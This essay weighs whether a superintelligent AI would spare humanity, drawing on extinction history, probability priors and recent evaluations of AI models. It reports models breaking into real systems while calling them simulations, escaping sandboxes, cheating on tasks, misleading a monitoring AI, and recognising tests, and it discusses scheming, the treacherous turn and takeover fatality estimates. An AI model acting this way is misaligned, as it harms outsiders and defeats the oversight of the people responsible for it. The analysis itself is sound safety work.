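Animals have often died out because people wanted their habitat for something else. The Xerces blue, a butterfly that lived on the sand dunes of San Francisco, disappeared in the early 1940s as the city spread over them, though nobody was trying to exterminate it. The dusky seaside sparrow, a subspecies found only in Florida, lost its habitat partly because officials flooded salt marshes to control mosquitoes near the Kennedy Space Center. Other marshes were lost to drainage and roads. The government eventually bought land for the sparrow and gave it legal protection,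 but the last one died in captivity at Walt Disney World in 1987.

What happened to the sparrow is closer to what pessimists expect from an indifferent AI than any case of hunting is. The people in charge were preparing to send astronauts to the Moon and found mosquitoes a nuisance. By the time enough people cared about the sparrow, too few birds were left. Slight concern is therefore risky to rely on, because it does little good if it comes after the damage.

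### When land was worth more than trade

The history of the Cherokee shows how trade can stop protecting the weaker side. In the eighteenth century, Cherokee hunters sold deerskins to British merchants for cloth, tools and guns. Both sides gained, as comparative advantage predicts. By the 1820s deer were scarcer and cotton planters wanted the land, and in 1829 a gold rush began on Cherokee territory in Georgia. The land had become worth more to white Americans than anything the Cherokee could sell them.

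The Cherokee did much of what one might advise a weaker party to do. They farmed, adopted a written constitution, published a newspaper and won a case in the Supreme Court in 1832. They had sympathisers in Congress, where the House of Representatives passed the Indian Removal Act in 1830 by only 102 votes to 97. In 1838 soldiers began forcing about 16,000 Cherokee to move to what is now Oklahoma. A common estimate is that 4,000 died.

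So being able to talk, trade and argue does not guarantee safety when the stronger side can take what it wants. The Cherokee lost their land and much of their power to govern themselves, but they did not die out, and the Cherokee Nation now has more than 400,000 citizens.

### Freitas-Groff's reference classes

Individual stories prove little, because each side can choose the ones that support it. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff tries to assess the risk from superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI) more systematically by using reference classes, which are groups of past events that resemble the one in question. The frequency of disaster in each class provides a starting probability, which a forecaster can adjust. He chooses six classes and uses each to estimate the probability of human extinction within 50 years, the share of the world's resources that AI would control,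 or both.

| Reference class | Extinction within 50 years: average (range) | AI's share of resources: average |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival of a much more capable species | 6.7% (0 to 67%) | 6% |
| Past inventions that might have seemed threatening or important | 3.9% (0.6% to 6.3%) | 14% |
| Products with serious defects | 2.3% (almost 0 to 58.5%) | not estimated |
| AI systems so far | 0.07% (0 to 0.1%) | 31% |
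| Other alleged extinction threats, such as asteroids and biological weapons | 0.005% (0 to 0.06%) | not estimated |
| Governments and corporations | not estimated | 20% |

The averages for extinction differ by a factor of more than a thousand. Some entries are only rough substitutes for what Freitas-Groff wanted to measure. The 14% figure is the chance that a major invention transforms the world, not that it causes extinction, and faulty cars are not much like an AI that kills everyone. He has little confidence in the class of existing AI systems because they have killed too few people for any statistical pattern to be reliable.

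He combines the classes in different ways and gets prior probabilities of extinction by 2070 from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, with averages between about 0.03% and 4%. His estimate of the share of humanity's resources that AI would control is much higher, with averages between 16% and 26%. The gap surprised him. But control by AI systems need not mean disempowerment, since people might still decide what those systems did.

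He gives the most weight to the arrival of a more capable species, and his estimate for this class depends heavily on which species he counts. About half of all megafauna species (very large animals such as mammoths) died out after humans arrived. But other great apes are also intelligent, and he knows of no extinctions they have caused. So he divides 50% by the eight living great ape species, including humans, which gives 6.25%. Dividing by 450 primate species gives 0.11%. His average includes all three figures, along with others. He also gives equal weight to two assumptions about speed, and under one of them an AI would cause practically no extinctions in its first 50 years.

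These divisions make sense if nobody knows whether an AI will be more like a human or a gorilla. They make much less sense if the AI already has the power to decide humanity's fate, because no gorilla has ever had that power over another species. Only the undivided human figures then apply. They include the 50% for megafauna, but also a projection that 16% of all mammal species will be extinct within a century. Even these figures cover many species, most of them very unlike humans.

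The class of past inventions has another problem. Freitas-Groff starts from a neutral assumption about the risk and updates it for each threatening invention that humans survived. After *n* such inventions and no extinctions, the estimated risk from the next one is

1 / (2 + 2*n*)

This estimate is 5% with nine inventions but would be 50% with none, so it depends heavily on the starting assumption. Nobody could have recorded a different result, because an invention that killed everyone would have left nobody to count it. Freitas-Groff raises this difficulty about natural disasters, but it also applies to inventions.

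In the forum discussion of *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, a reader suggested that the closest parallel is the fate of other human species when *Homo sapiens* appeared. Freitas-Groff had looked into this and concluded that our species might have driven about one in 18 of them to extinction, probably the Neanderthals. He thought the evidence better supported climate change as the main cause of the other losses, and he did not count species that disappeared by interbreeding. But several of the 18 had died out long before they could have met *Homo sapiens*, and none of those still alive when our species spread out of Africa survives as a separate species today. One in 18 is therefore a poor guide to what happens when two kinds of human compete, although these losses do not show that our ancestors killed the other species.

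Freitas-Groff says his own estimates of all these risks are higher than his priors. He offers the priors as a starting point, but they are more useful for showing which comparison a forecaster relies on. Only two of the figures he uses for extinction are above 50%, as a forecaster would need to support the view that extinction is more likely than not. One is the 67% of megafauna genera, or groups of closely related species, that died out after humans arrived. The other is the 58.5% of car models recalled within 50 years, which is very weak evidence about extinction.

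### Whether coexistence is the normal outcome

In an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Brennan-Marquez argues that even an AI with goals opposed to ours would probably leave humans alone or cooperate with them. He describes three common ways that unequal creatures with different goals coexist.

- **Mutual benefit.** Gelada monkeys let Ethiopian wolves walk among their young. The leading explanation is that the wolves keep other predators away, and catch more rodents when the monkeys are around.
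- **Avoidance.** People could probably wipe out most jellyfish, but it is easier to swim somewhere else. Rival criminal gangs also tend to divide up territory, since a war to the finish would hurt both sides.
- **Indifference.** People hardly ever think about plankton, and most plankton come to no harm from this.

He then argues that greater intelligence would not make catastrophe more likely. It would make humans easier to kill, but also easier to avoid or cooperate with. An AI that wanted a rare orchid could build robots to find it or pay people to look. He sees no reason to expect one effect to outweigh the other, so he thinks the best forecast is that the past pattern will continue.

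All his examples are creatures that still exist. Looking only at surviving species makes coexistence seem almost universal, because it leaves out species that died out, such as mammoths. Large animals allow a fairer count because fossils also record the extinct species. By Freitas-Groff's figures, humans wiped out 62% to 80% of megafauna in the Americas and Australia, where they arrived suddenly, and 11% to 26% in Africa and Eurasia, where they had lived far longer.

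Counting plankton introduces a different bias. Brennan-Marquez treats the vast number of ocean species that people seldom meet as evidence for coexistence, but including them can hide a high extinction rate among species whose habitat people want. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people want the habitat of 100 species and have no use for the habitat of another 900. If 60 of the 100 die out and all of the 900 survive, only 6% of species are lost overall, even though a species whose habitat people wanted had a 60% chance of extinction. Humans have more in common with the 100, because they live on land that an AI might want for power stations and factories, and they could build a rival AI.

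Megafauna are also an unrepresentative sample, because they breed slowly, provide a lot of meat and cannot negotiate. Generalizing from mammoths would make us too pessimistic about animals such as squirrels, and perhaps about humans. Brennan-Marquez acknowledges that indifference can be deadly, as it is for rainforest plants and animals, but his claim is about how often this happens.

The historical evidence is harder to reconcile with his view that greater capability leaves the odds unchanged. Freitas-Groff notes that species now die out 100 to 1,000 times faster than normal. As humans became more capable, they became much better at cooperating with a few species, such as honeybees, and much more dangerous to the rest. They later started conservation programmes, so the trend may not continue for ever. But anyone extrapolating from the past would expect a more capable newcomer to cause more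 extinctions.

Brennan-Marquez also considers some forms of domestication acceptable, and suggests that Bengal cats live better because they don't have to find their own food. Many people would object to being kept as pets, however comfortable they were. Under his definition of catastrophe, a world where humans had become an AI's pets could still count as a success.

### How a superintelligence would differ from humans

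Humans are only one example, and their kindness may owe a good deal to how they evolved, as Yudkowsky argued. People feel it more easily for a foal or a robin than for a mule. Without it, there might have been no conservation laws. We can't learn from the history of conservation whether an AI would acquire anything similar.

People also kept many animals because they had no substitute for them. They needed horses for thousands of years and still need bees. A superintelligence could presumably invent replacements for humans much faster than people invented replacements for horses, so usefulness would protect humans for less time.

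Other differences favour humans. Saving a marsh may mean giving up a road, a farm or somebody's job, and poor people have often had no good alternative to clearing a forest. A superintelligence with a whole solar system to use would give up a far smaller share of its wealth by leaving the Earth alone. The people who hunted mammoths also could not have known that they were killing the last ones, and the builders of San Francisco were not thinking about butterflies. A superintelligence would know what its factories would do to humans, so if it cared about them even slightly, it would be much less likely to destroy them by oversight than people have been to destroy other species.

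## What the behaviour of current AI models shows

A superintelligence that knew what its factories would do to humans would be more careful only if it acted on that knowledge. No current AI model is better than the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. But models have become much more capable in the past few years, so researchers can check whether they have also become more careful.

### Models that explained away the evidence

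In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic examined four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during tests of hacking skill. Each model had to find a hidden piece of information belonging to a fictional company. Its instructions said that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it access.

In the incident that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software on a public site that programmers download code from. Computers at 15 outside organisations installed the software, and the model used information from one of them to get into a security company's database. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation.

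Anthropic at first took this for a genuine mistake, but later experiments made that doubtful. Researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence one piece at a time, and the copies judged that 79% of it probably came from real systems. The model could therefore tell that the internet was real, but it seldom did so while working on the task. During the incident, it clearly recognised such evidence after only about 1% of its actions.

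The researchers also replayed the moment just before the model committed itself to its plan. When they added clearer signs that the internet was real, the model said that it might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%. But it went ahead in about 45% of replays with or without those signs. Stating outright that the target was on the public internet stopped the model from using its original route, although in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. At another point, a researcher asked the model how likely the target was to be real, and it answered 5%. When the researcher asked why it was going ahead despite that risk, it lowered its estimate to between 1% and 2%.

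Anthropic calls the two faults biased reasoning and recklessness. Both are evidence against the claim that agents act less rashly when they reason better. Mythos 5 could reason well enough, but it used much of that ability to defend a decision it had already made. A more capable model might just produce more convincing excuses. Mythos 5's excuses already misled one of Anthropic's monitoring systems, which uses another AI model to look for dangerous behaviour. The monitor flagged about 1% of the actions when it could read Mythos 5's reasoning, and about half when it could not.

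The other models behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 realised that it was attacking a real company but assumed it had permission, because the company had almost the same name as the fictional one. It rarely questioned this assumption, but whenever researchers asked who had given it permission, it admitted that it had none. An unreleased research model concluded that it was on a replica of the entire internet. It stopped its attack when it discovered that it was on the real internet, but in most replays it carried on. An early version of Opus 4.6 tried eight times to abandon a task that had become impossible.

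Anthropic found no sign that any of the models had hidden their actions, worked with other AIs or pursued goals of their own. The models were trying to complete the hacking exercises they had been given. Mythos 5 mostly stopped when it learned for certain that its target was real, which a paperclip maximizer would not do. But an AI can harm outsiders without a secret plan or hostility. It may be enough that it puts a lot of weight on finishing its task and too little on checking who else is affected.

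The incidents also give some reason to doubt that an AI would spare humans because it might be in a simulation. In Anthropic's later reconstructions of the hacking test, every model that did something severely harmful believed that its surroundings, or the people in them, were fake in some way. These models treated a simulation as a place where nobody could get hurt. Such doubts will make an AI behave better only if it also thinks that somebody is judging its conduct.

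### Whether newer models are more careful

Anthropic built two kinds of scenario to compare its models. In the first, the model could complete a hacking exercise only by breaking the rules. In the second, it could complete an ordinary programming task only by probing or breaking out of a sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. The table shows how often each model did something severely harmful in the first and tried to get out in the second.

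| Model | Severe harm in the hacking exercise | Attempted escape from the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

More capable models did not reliably act with more care. Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic describes as the most capable model in one of its comparisons of this group, never tried to leave the sandbox, but it did something severely harmful in a third of the hacking exercises, more often than several weaker models. These rates are probably higher than they would be in ordinary use, because another AI was trying to provoke bad behaviour.

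Later models did much better in a different test. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports on more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, most of which a model could solve only by escaping. Mythos 5 used passwords or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of the scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Mythos 5.2, the most restrained of the three, was also the best at finding security flaws.

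That is good news, but the cause may have been better training. Before releasing Mythos 5, Anthropic prepared exercises in which the task was impossible and the model was rewarded only for accepting this. It trained one version of the model with these exercises and another without them. There were weak signs that the exercises made the model lazy. Employees found the version trained without them much more usable, and it did only slightly worse on tests of behaviour. Anthropic therefore released that version, and now thinks this was a mistake.

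In a follow-up experiment, researchers took a half-trained copy of Mythos 5 and gave it a wider range of such exercises. The copy averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 (best) to 10 (worst), while the released model averaged 4.1. Training can also make a model worse. In a reconstruction of a July 2026 incident involving OpenAI, none of the eight models in the table attacked a simulated version of the AI platform Hugging Face, but a version of Opus 4.8 that researchers had trained to exploit loopholes did so in 38% of runs. The two versions of Opus 4.8 presumably had similar abilities, so intelligence is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

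Comparisons between companies are consistent with this. In December 2026 the security firm Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which measures, among other things, how often AI agents cheat by passing a task's test without doing the task. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports a rate of 0.8% over 25 scenarios for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the lowest of any model, and 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. At the high end, iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7.

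Two of the most capable models available therefore cheat very little, and a defender of the first argument could cite this as evidence. But capability varies much less between these systems than cheating does, and OpenAI and Anthropic took the top seven places between them, so a company's methods probably matter a lot. The figures also depend on the test. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1% on Gray Swan's tracker but 11% on CheatBench, a similar test from the non-profit Center for AI Safety. According to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*, that was still by far the best result on CheatBench, where Grok scored 78%.

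Even a low rate can add up. Suppose an agent has 100 chances to cheat in a day and takes each with a probability of 0.8%, independently of the others. The chance that it cheats at least once is

1 − 0.992<sup>100</sup> ≈ 55%

At 4.1% per chance, it is about 98%. Most of this cheating would be trivial, such as faking part of a report, but an AI that controlled people's food or air would also face many decisions every day.

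Models often cheat even though they understand the rules. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) described models that knew users did not want them to cheat, and rejected cheating when asked, but cheated anyway. In July 2026 the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published results from hacking tests in which it counted any action that broke a rule or went outside the permitted scope as cheating. All five leading models it tested cheated, at rates between 7.8% and 14.1% according to The Decoder, and the automated monitor may have missed some cases. One of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, raised concerns about forbidden actions and then carried them out. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that when testers asked the models about their cheating afterwards, the models called it wrong less than half the time.

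Reminding a model of a rule helps, but the effect fades. When researchers reminded Mythos 5 which systems it was allowed to touch, it stopped immediately in 90% of replays. When it had taken three more turns after the reminder, it stopped in only 40%. It could still read the rule, but its own recent activity had more influence on what it did next.

### Agents that expect to succeed

Caution also requires an agent to know when it might be wrong. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 100 difficult programming tasks. For each task, one copy of a model wrote a solution and another copy estimated the probability that it would work. Some copies estimated this before the work began, some during it and some after reading the finished solution.

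| Model | Average estimate after reading the solution | Actual success rate | Average estimate when told to look for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | about 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | about 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | about 47% |

Telling the model to search for faults reduced its overconfidence by 13 to 15 percentage points, but still left it very overconfident. GPT's confidence fell by about the same amount for good and bad solutions, so it got no better at telling them apart. Reading the solution didn't help the models predict which tasks would fail either. Their predictions were slightly better before they had seen any attempt, though the difference was too small to be statistically reliable.

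Consulting several models would not have protected much against wrong predictions. In 87% of cases, all three agreed before the work began on whether the task would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

Overconfidence like this would be dangerous in an AI considering an irreversible step. Suppose a plan would gain the AI one unit if it succeeded and cause it to lose two if it failed. The plan has an expected gain of 0.31 units at Gemini's estimate of 77%, but an expected loss of 1.34 units at the true rate of 22%. Overconfidence also weakens the argument from option value, because an AI that is wrongly sure that humans are useless will see no point in waiting to find out more.

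However, an overconfident AI might attack too early, fail and reveal its intentions while people could still stop it. Overconfidence is worst for humans when the AI is able to destroy them and wrongly concludes that it should.

The three models in the study are now about a year old, and Kaddour and colleagues did not investigate whether larger models are better calibrated. The problem had not entirely disappeared by November 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's finding that Mythos 5.2 showed "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment" in biology exercises, including a tendency to overestimate how original its ideas were. Still, a superintelligence would probably be much better at estimating its chance of success, because this is a cognitive task and an AI that did it badly would lose to rivals that did it well.

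### How models weigh human lives

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tried to measure what 23 language models value. They showed each model pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property", and asked which it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked repeatedly and swapped the order of the options. They then gave each outcome a number, its utility, so that the differences between the numbers predicted the model's choices as well as possible.

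The method worked better for larger models because their choices were more consistent. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes were circular, meaning that the model preferred the first to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models chose the answer with the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

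To compare lives, Mazeika and colleagues varied the number of people in each outcome and fitted a curve:

U(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b*

Here *N* is the number of people, and *a* and *b* are constants for each group. The researchers calculated an exchange rate between two groups by finding the numbers of people at which their utilities were equal. The choices made by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, implied that one Japanese life was worth about ten American lives. They also implied that its own wellbeing was worth more than that of a middle-class American. The model might deny valuing one country's people above another's if asked directly.

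These results are disturbing, but the curve can make a modest preference look enormous. If two groups have the same *a*, an exchange rate of ten to one means only that their *b* values differ by *a* ln 10, which is the utility the model gains when the number of people in a single group rises from one to ten. The same curve implies that going from eight billion people to four billion is no worse than going from two people to one, since both halve the number. It would be unwise to conclude that GPT-4o thinks so, because the curve may not hold for such large numbers, and the exchange rates call for similar caution.

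The method also measures what a model chooses when its answers have no consequences. Models that reject cheating in conversation may still cheat on real tasks, and a model that ranks its own wellbeing highly on a questionnaire might do nothing to protect it.

Taken at face value, the findings show that GPT-4o gave some weight to human lives and so was not indifferent to people. This fits Christiano's expectation that systems trained on human writing would acquire at least a little concern for people. The weights were also strange and apparently unintended, which fits the worry that this concern would be distorted. An AI that valued its own wellbeing above one person's might still spare humanity if that took very few resources, but it might treat people unequally or change them.

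Larger models generally disliked gaining power through coercion more than smaller ones did. They were also more opposed to future changes in their values, as Bostrom's argument about preserving goals would predict. Mazeika and colleagues say this does not show that current models actively resist such changes. In another experiment, they trained a model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, which reduced its political bias even in situations the training had not covered. So people could still change these values, at least in the models available then.

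### Whether good behaviour is evidence

A pessimist may object that a dangerous AI would behave well until it no longer had to, so tests reveal little about it. In *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, the legal scholar John Danaher compares this objection to an argument about God.

Some philosophers argue that pointless suffering is evidence against a perfectly good and all-powerful God. William Rowe gives the example of a deer that suffers in a forest fire with nobody there to see it. He argues that because its suffering doesn't seem to serve any greater good, it probably doesn't serve one. Sceptical theists reject that inference, arguing that humans know so little about what is good, and about how good and evil are connected, that God could easily have a reason humans cannot see.

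Critics of AI pessimism make a similar inference from appearances when they suggest keeping a new AI in a closed, simulated world and releasing it only after it has behaved well many times. In his 2014 book, Bostrom replied that an unfriendly AI might take a "treacherous turn", behaving well while it was weak and showing its real goals once nobody could stop it. It might also encourage its makers to destroy it, expecting them to build another AI with similar goals. Danaher cannot tell from the book how much good behaviour would reassure Bostrom.

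Danaher is sympathetic to people who worry about AI and says that legitimate concerns could survive his criticism. He argues that the comparison could either reduce the pessimists' position to absurdity or give people another reason to share it. A belief that no observation could count against looks unreasonable, but if nothing could show that a superintelligence was safe, that would also be a strong reason not to build one.

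The comparison with sceptical theism fits the argument for safety at least as well. Sceptical theists defend a superior being whose actions look terrible. Someone who trusted a superintelligence to act only on well-grounded reasons could likewise defend it after it had started killing people, by saying it must know something we don't. If humans cannot judge its reasons, they cannot use its apparent cruelty to show that those reasons are bad.

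Tests can still be informative, depending on how well a dangerous AI could recognise them. Suppose there is initially a 10% chance that an AI is dangerous, and that a safe AI would pass every test. Let *q* be the probability that a dangerous AI would also pass them all. After it has passed, the probability that it is dangerous is

0.1*q* / (0.1*q* + 0.9)

If a dangerous AI could not recognise tests and failed 5% of them, it would have only a 0.6% chance of passing 100 in a row. Passing all 100 would therefore lower the probability that the AI is dangerous from 10% to less than 0.1%. If a dangerous AI could recognise every test and so always passed, the probability would stay at 10%. If there were an even chance that it could recognise every test, 100 passes would lower the probability to about 5.3%, and further tests would barely reduce it. Bostrom's objection is therefore decisive only if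 a dangerous AI can almost always recognise a test, but even a moderate chance of this limits how much reassurance testing can provide.

Current models often recognise when they are being tested. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* describes a 2025 model that showed this awareness about 13% of the time and generally behaved unusually well afterwards. When researchers weakened the internal signals associated with fake or suspicious material, the model sometimes behaved worse, but still at least as well as earlier Claude models, so test awareness explained only part of its improvement. Anthropic suspected that recognising a test merely reminded the model of its principles, and saw no sign that it was trying to deceive anyone.

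Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, which share the same underlying model, said more often than any other recent Claude model that they suspected they were being tested. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic says this makes their real-world behaviour harder to predict. The suspicion also makes it harder to know how much of the fall from 39% to 3.1% would carry over to ordinary use. Such suspicion could make a model look either safer or more dangerous in tests than it is. Sonnet 4.5 behaved better when it thought researchers were examining its conduct, while Mythos 5 behaved worse when it thought its victims were not real.

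Researchers can also copy an AI, replay its decisions, change what it remembers and examine its internal activity, none of which anyone can do with God. All of these methods helped Anthropic question Mythos 5's account of itself, although the evidence from its internal activity was weak. Anthropic also searched about 481 million records of its models at work, including in training and testing, and found no other incident as serious as the four it had reported. An AI that wanted to hide its goals would have had to do so consistently across all that work, or deceive the Claude model that reviewed the suspicious records.

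This evidence could become less reliable as models improve. Mantas Mazeika, who also worked on CheatBench, told IT Brew that training may accidentally teach models to evade the systems that monitor them, which he said was mainly a theoretical problem until recently. Bad behaviour will usually remain informative, though, because a dangerous AI has little reason to look more dangerous than it is.

### What would carry over to a superintelligence

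A superintelligence would probably judge its own success more accurately than current models do, but it might share their recklessness. Mythos 5 was able to understand the evidence and still went wrong. A smarter system with the same priorities would be better at telling a real company from a simulated one, but this would help people only if the system cared about the difference.

The improvement from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2 also depended on people at Anthropic, who noticed the failures, looked for their causes and kept training new models. Developers could repeat this process for as long as they remained in control. After a takeover, nobody could retrain the AI, so any remaining fault would stay unless the AI itself chose to remove it. According to The Decoder, UK AISI warns that cheating could have more serious consequences as models become more capable, even if they cheat no more often.

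The test results also do not give probabilities of extinction. A rate of 3.1% describes how often one model crossed a boundary in a particular set of scenarios, most of which gave it no other way to succeed. A decision about whether to keep humans might come only once, in a situation unlike any of those scenarios. Copies of the same model would also tend to make the same choice, so a million copies would not give a million independent chances that one would object.

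## Estimates of the probability of extinction or conversion

One way to estimate the probability of each outcome without knowing how a superintelligence would treat humans is to use the principle of indifference, which gives every possible outcome the same probability when there is no reason to favour any of them. This principle seems to fit the argument from unpredictability, whose conclusion is that nobody can foresee what the AI would decide.

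### What ignorance alone supports

Suppose a superintelligence can decide humanity's fate, and an estimate treats each possible outcome as equally likely. If the only outcomes are that humans survive or die out, the probability of extinction is 50%. If the outcomes are instead that the AI leaves humans alone, keeps them under its management, converts them or kills them, the probability of extinction falls to 25%, even though nobody has learned anything about the AI.

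Dividing an outcome into parts also changes the estimates of its probability. For example, the AI might kill people for their resources, because they are a threat, or by accident. It might convert them by altering their minds, making unwanted copies of them or replacing them with substitutes.

| Outcomes on the list | Extinction | Conversion | Survival as humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Die out, or survive | 50% | not on the list | 50% |
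| Killed, converted, kept, or left alone | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| The same, with three ways of killing | 50% | 17% | 33% |
| The same, with three ways of converting | 17% | 50% | 33% |

Nothing about AI makes one of these lists the right one, so the principle doesn't support the common claim that the odds must be even because nobody knows what will happen. Complete ignorance is compatible with any probability from 0% to 100%. This doesn't undermine the argument from unpredictability, whose conclusion is only that humans have no assurance of survival, but deriving an estimate from that argument requires additional assumptions or evidence.

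### Counting the possible goals

Some people base their estimates on counting the goals an AI might have. *Counting arguments in AI safety* sets out the reasoning that only a tiny fraction of possible goals are compatible with human survival, so unless training strongly favours those goals, a superintelligence will probably end up with a different one. If every goal is assumed to be equally likely, this argument applies the principle of indifference again, to a much longer list of possibilities.

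In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) criticize a similar argument that AIs might become "schemers", which deceive their makers to gain power. According to this argument, a schemer could have almost any ultimate goal, while an AI that doesn't scheme must have a harmless one, so there seem to be far more possible schemers. Belrose and Pope object that the same reasoning would show that neural networks cannot learn anything useful.

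Suppose a network has learned to tell cats from dogs and now sees 20 new pictures. It could label them in 2<sup>20</sup> ways, or about a million, and only 211 of these, roughly one in 5,000, get at least 18 pictures right. Networks still often label new pictures very well, because training does not choose at random among all the rules that fit the examples. Someone who relied on counting would expect the network to do no better than a coin toss.

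In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges compares counting arguments about AI to an argument against evolution. Creationists count the possible sequences of a protein, point out that hardly any work, and conclude that nature could never have found a working one by chance. But natural selection doesn't pick sequences at random, just as training doesn't pick goals at random.

Defenders of the counting argument have replied that networks label new pictures well only because engineers spent years finding methods that work. Nobody has yet found equally reliable methods for giving an AI the right goals. Training also cannot favour one goal over another if both lead to the same behaviour in every example. In one experiment, researchers trained a program to collect a coin that always lay at the right-hand edge of a video-game level. When they moved the coin, the program often ran past it to the edge.

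That experiment partly supports each side. The program learned the wrong goal, but that goal was close to the one its makers intended and nothing like a random draw from all possible goals. Moving the coin in a small share of the training levels also greatly reduced the problem.

Belrose and Pope are right that the number of possible goals is a poor guide to which goal an AI will have. But refuting an argument for a high probability does not show that the probability is low. Readers of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* had much the same dispute. One said that an alien mind is unlikely because developers are deliberately trying to build minds like ours. Another answered that developers grow these systems by a process they don't fully understand, and can only hope that good behaviour reflects good goals. How often it does depends on how training works, and can't be determined by counting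 possible goals.

### Three factors

A more useful approach is to extend the earlier formula for extinction so that it covers conversion and the chance that somebody builds a superintelligence at all:

P(death or conversion) = P(built) × P(takeover | built) × P(death or conversion | takeover)

The formula leaves out cases in which people deliberately hand over power, or kill each other with the help of weaker AI. With invented figures of 80%, 30% and 40%, it gives an overall probability of 9.6%.

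If someone accepted the argument from well-grounded reasons and lowered the last factor from 40% to 5%, the overall probability would fall to 1.2%. They might also lower the second factor, because an AI that avoided rash and irreversible steps might never seize power. The argument doesn't affect the probability that someone builds the system.

Someone who accepts the argument from unpredictability cannot be confident in any particular figure for the last factor, but can still consider some overall probabilities more reasonable than others. In the example, the first two factors multiply to 24%, so the overall probability cannot exceed that, whatever the AI would decide. Unpredictability may also raise the second factor, since developers will find it harder to contain a system whose actions they cannot foresee.

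The multiplication works only if each factor takes account of the ones before it. An AI that has seized power against its makers' intentions is already unusual. One reader of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* argued that if developers managed to make an AI care about people in the right way, there would probably be no takeover. Suppose 60% of possible AIs would care about humans, and those that care would take over 10% of the time, while the rest would do so 40% of the time. Among the AIs that take over, the share that care is

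0.6 × 0.1 / (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.4) ≈ 27%

Someone who used 60% for the AIs that had taken over would be much too optimistic.

### Greenblatt's calculation

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt tried to estimate the last factor step by step. All his figures assume that a takeover has happened.

His definition of death is unusually broad. It includes changing people without their informed consent, if they would find the change as bad as death or if it turns them into extremely different people. An AI that rewired everyone's brain to approve of it would count as having killed everyone. Uploading people against their will would also count as killing them, unless they would accept it on reflection. He counts humans as extinct if the takeover causes all of them to die in this sense within 300 years. His estimate therefore covers ordinary extinction and most of what "conversion"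 means.

He starts with the danger that an AI's industrial expansion would make the Earth uninhabitable. He thinks it about 85% likely that the AI would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive, either because it cared about them or because someone else would reward it. He puts the chance that a slight motive would not be enough at about 20%. This leaves

0.85 × 0.8 = 68%

which he rounds to 70%, as the chance that a motive exists and is enough. He then allows a 30% chance that the AI has a much stronger motive, worth more than a thousandth of its resources. This reduces the 20% to about 15% and raises the result to about 72%. The AI might also not want to expand quickly. After these adjustments, he estimates a 25% chance that industrial expansion kills a large share of humanity, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

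He adds two causes of death. An AI might actively want to kill people or do something equally bad to them, perhaps because training gave it strange preferences about humans. People might also die in the takeover itself or in earlier failed attempts.

| Cause | Deaths | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% chance that a large share die | 15% |
| An AI that wants to kill or alter people | 8% chance that many die | 4% |
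| The takeover and earlier attempts | About 25% of people on average | 5% |

The figures for the takeover assume that industrial expansion does not kill everyone. Adding the chances of extinction gives 24%. Treating the three causes as independent gives 22.5%, and Greenblatt rounds to about 25%. In the other 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die. The average share of people who die is then

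0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 51%

or about half of everyone alive.

Greenblatt describes his notes as low-effort and the topic as very speculative. His result depends heavily on the 85% estimate. In a later comment, he gave about a 35% chance that an AI would care enough by itself. He gave a 75% chance that trade with distant civilisations would provide a motive, as long as the AI cared about such trade and nobody offered more for something else. If the two were independent, the chance of at least one motive would be 1 − 0.65 × 0.25, or 84%.

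Most of the 85% therefore depends on buyers whom nobody has observed. Without them, the chance that a motive exists and is enough would be about 0.35 × 0.85, or 30%. Industrial expansion would then kill a large share of humanity after roughly 70% of takeovers, compared with Greenblatt's original 25%. By the time of that comment, he had raised his estimate of the chance that industrial expansion would kill most people, or do something similarly bad to them, to about 35%, but he kept his estimate for extinction at about 25%.

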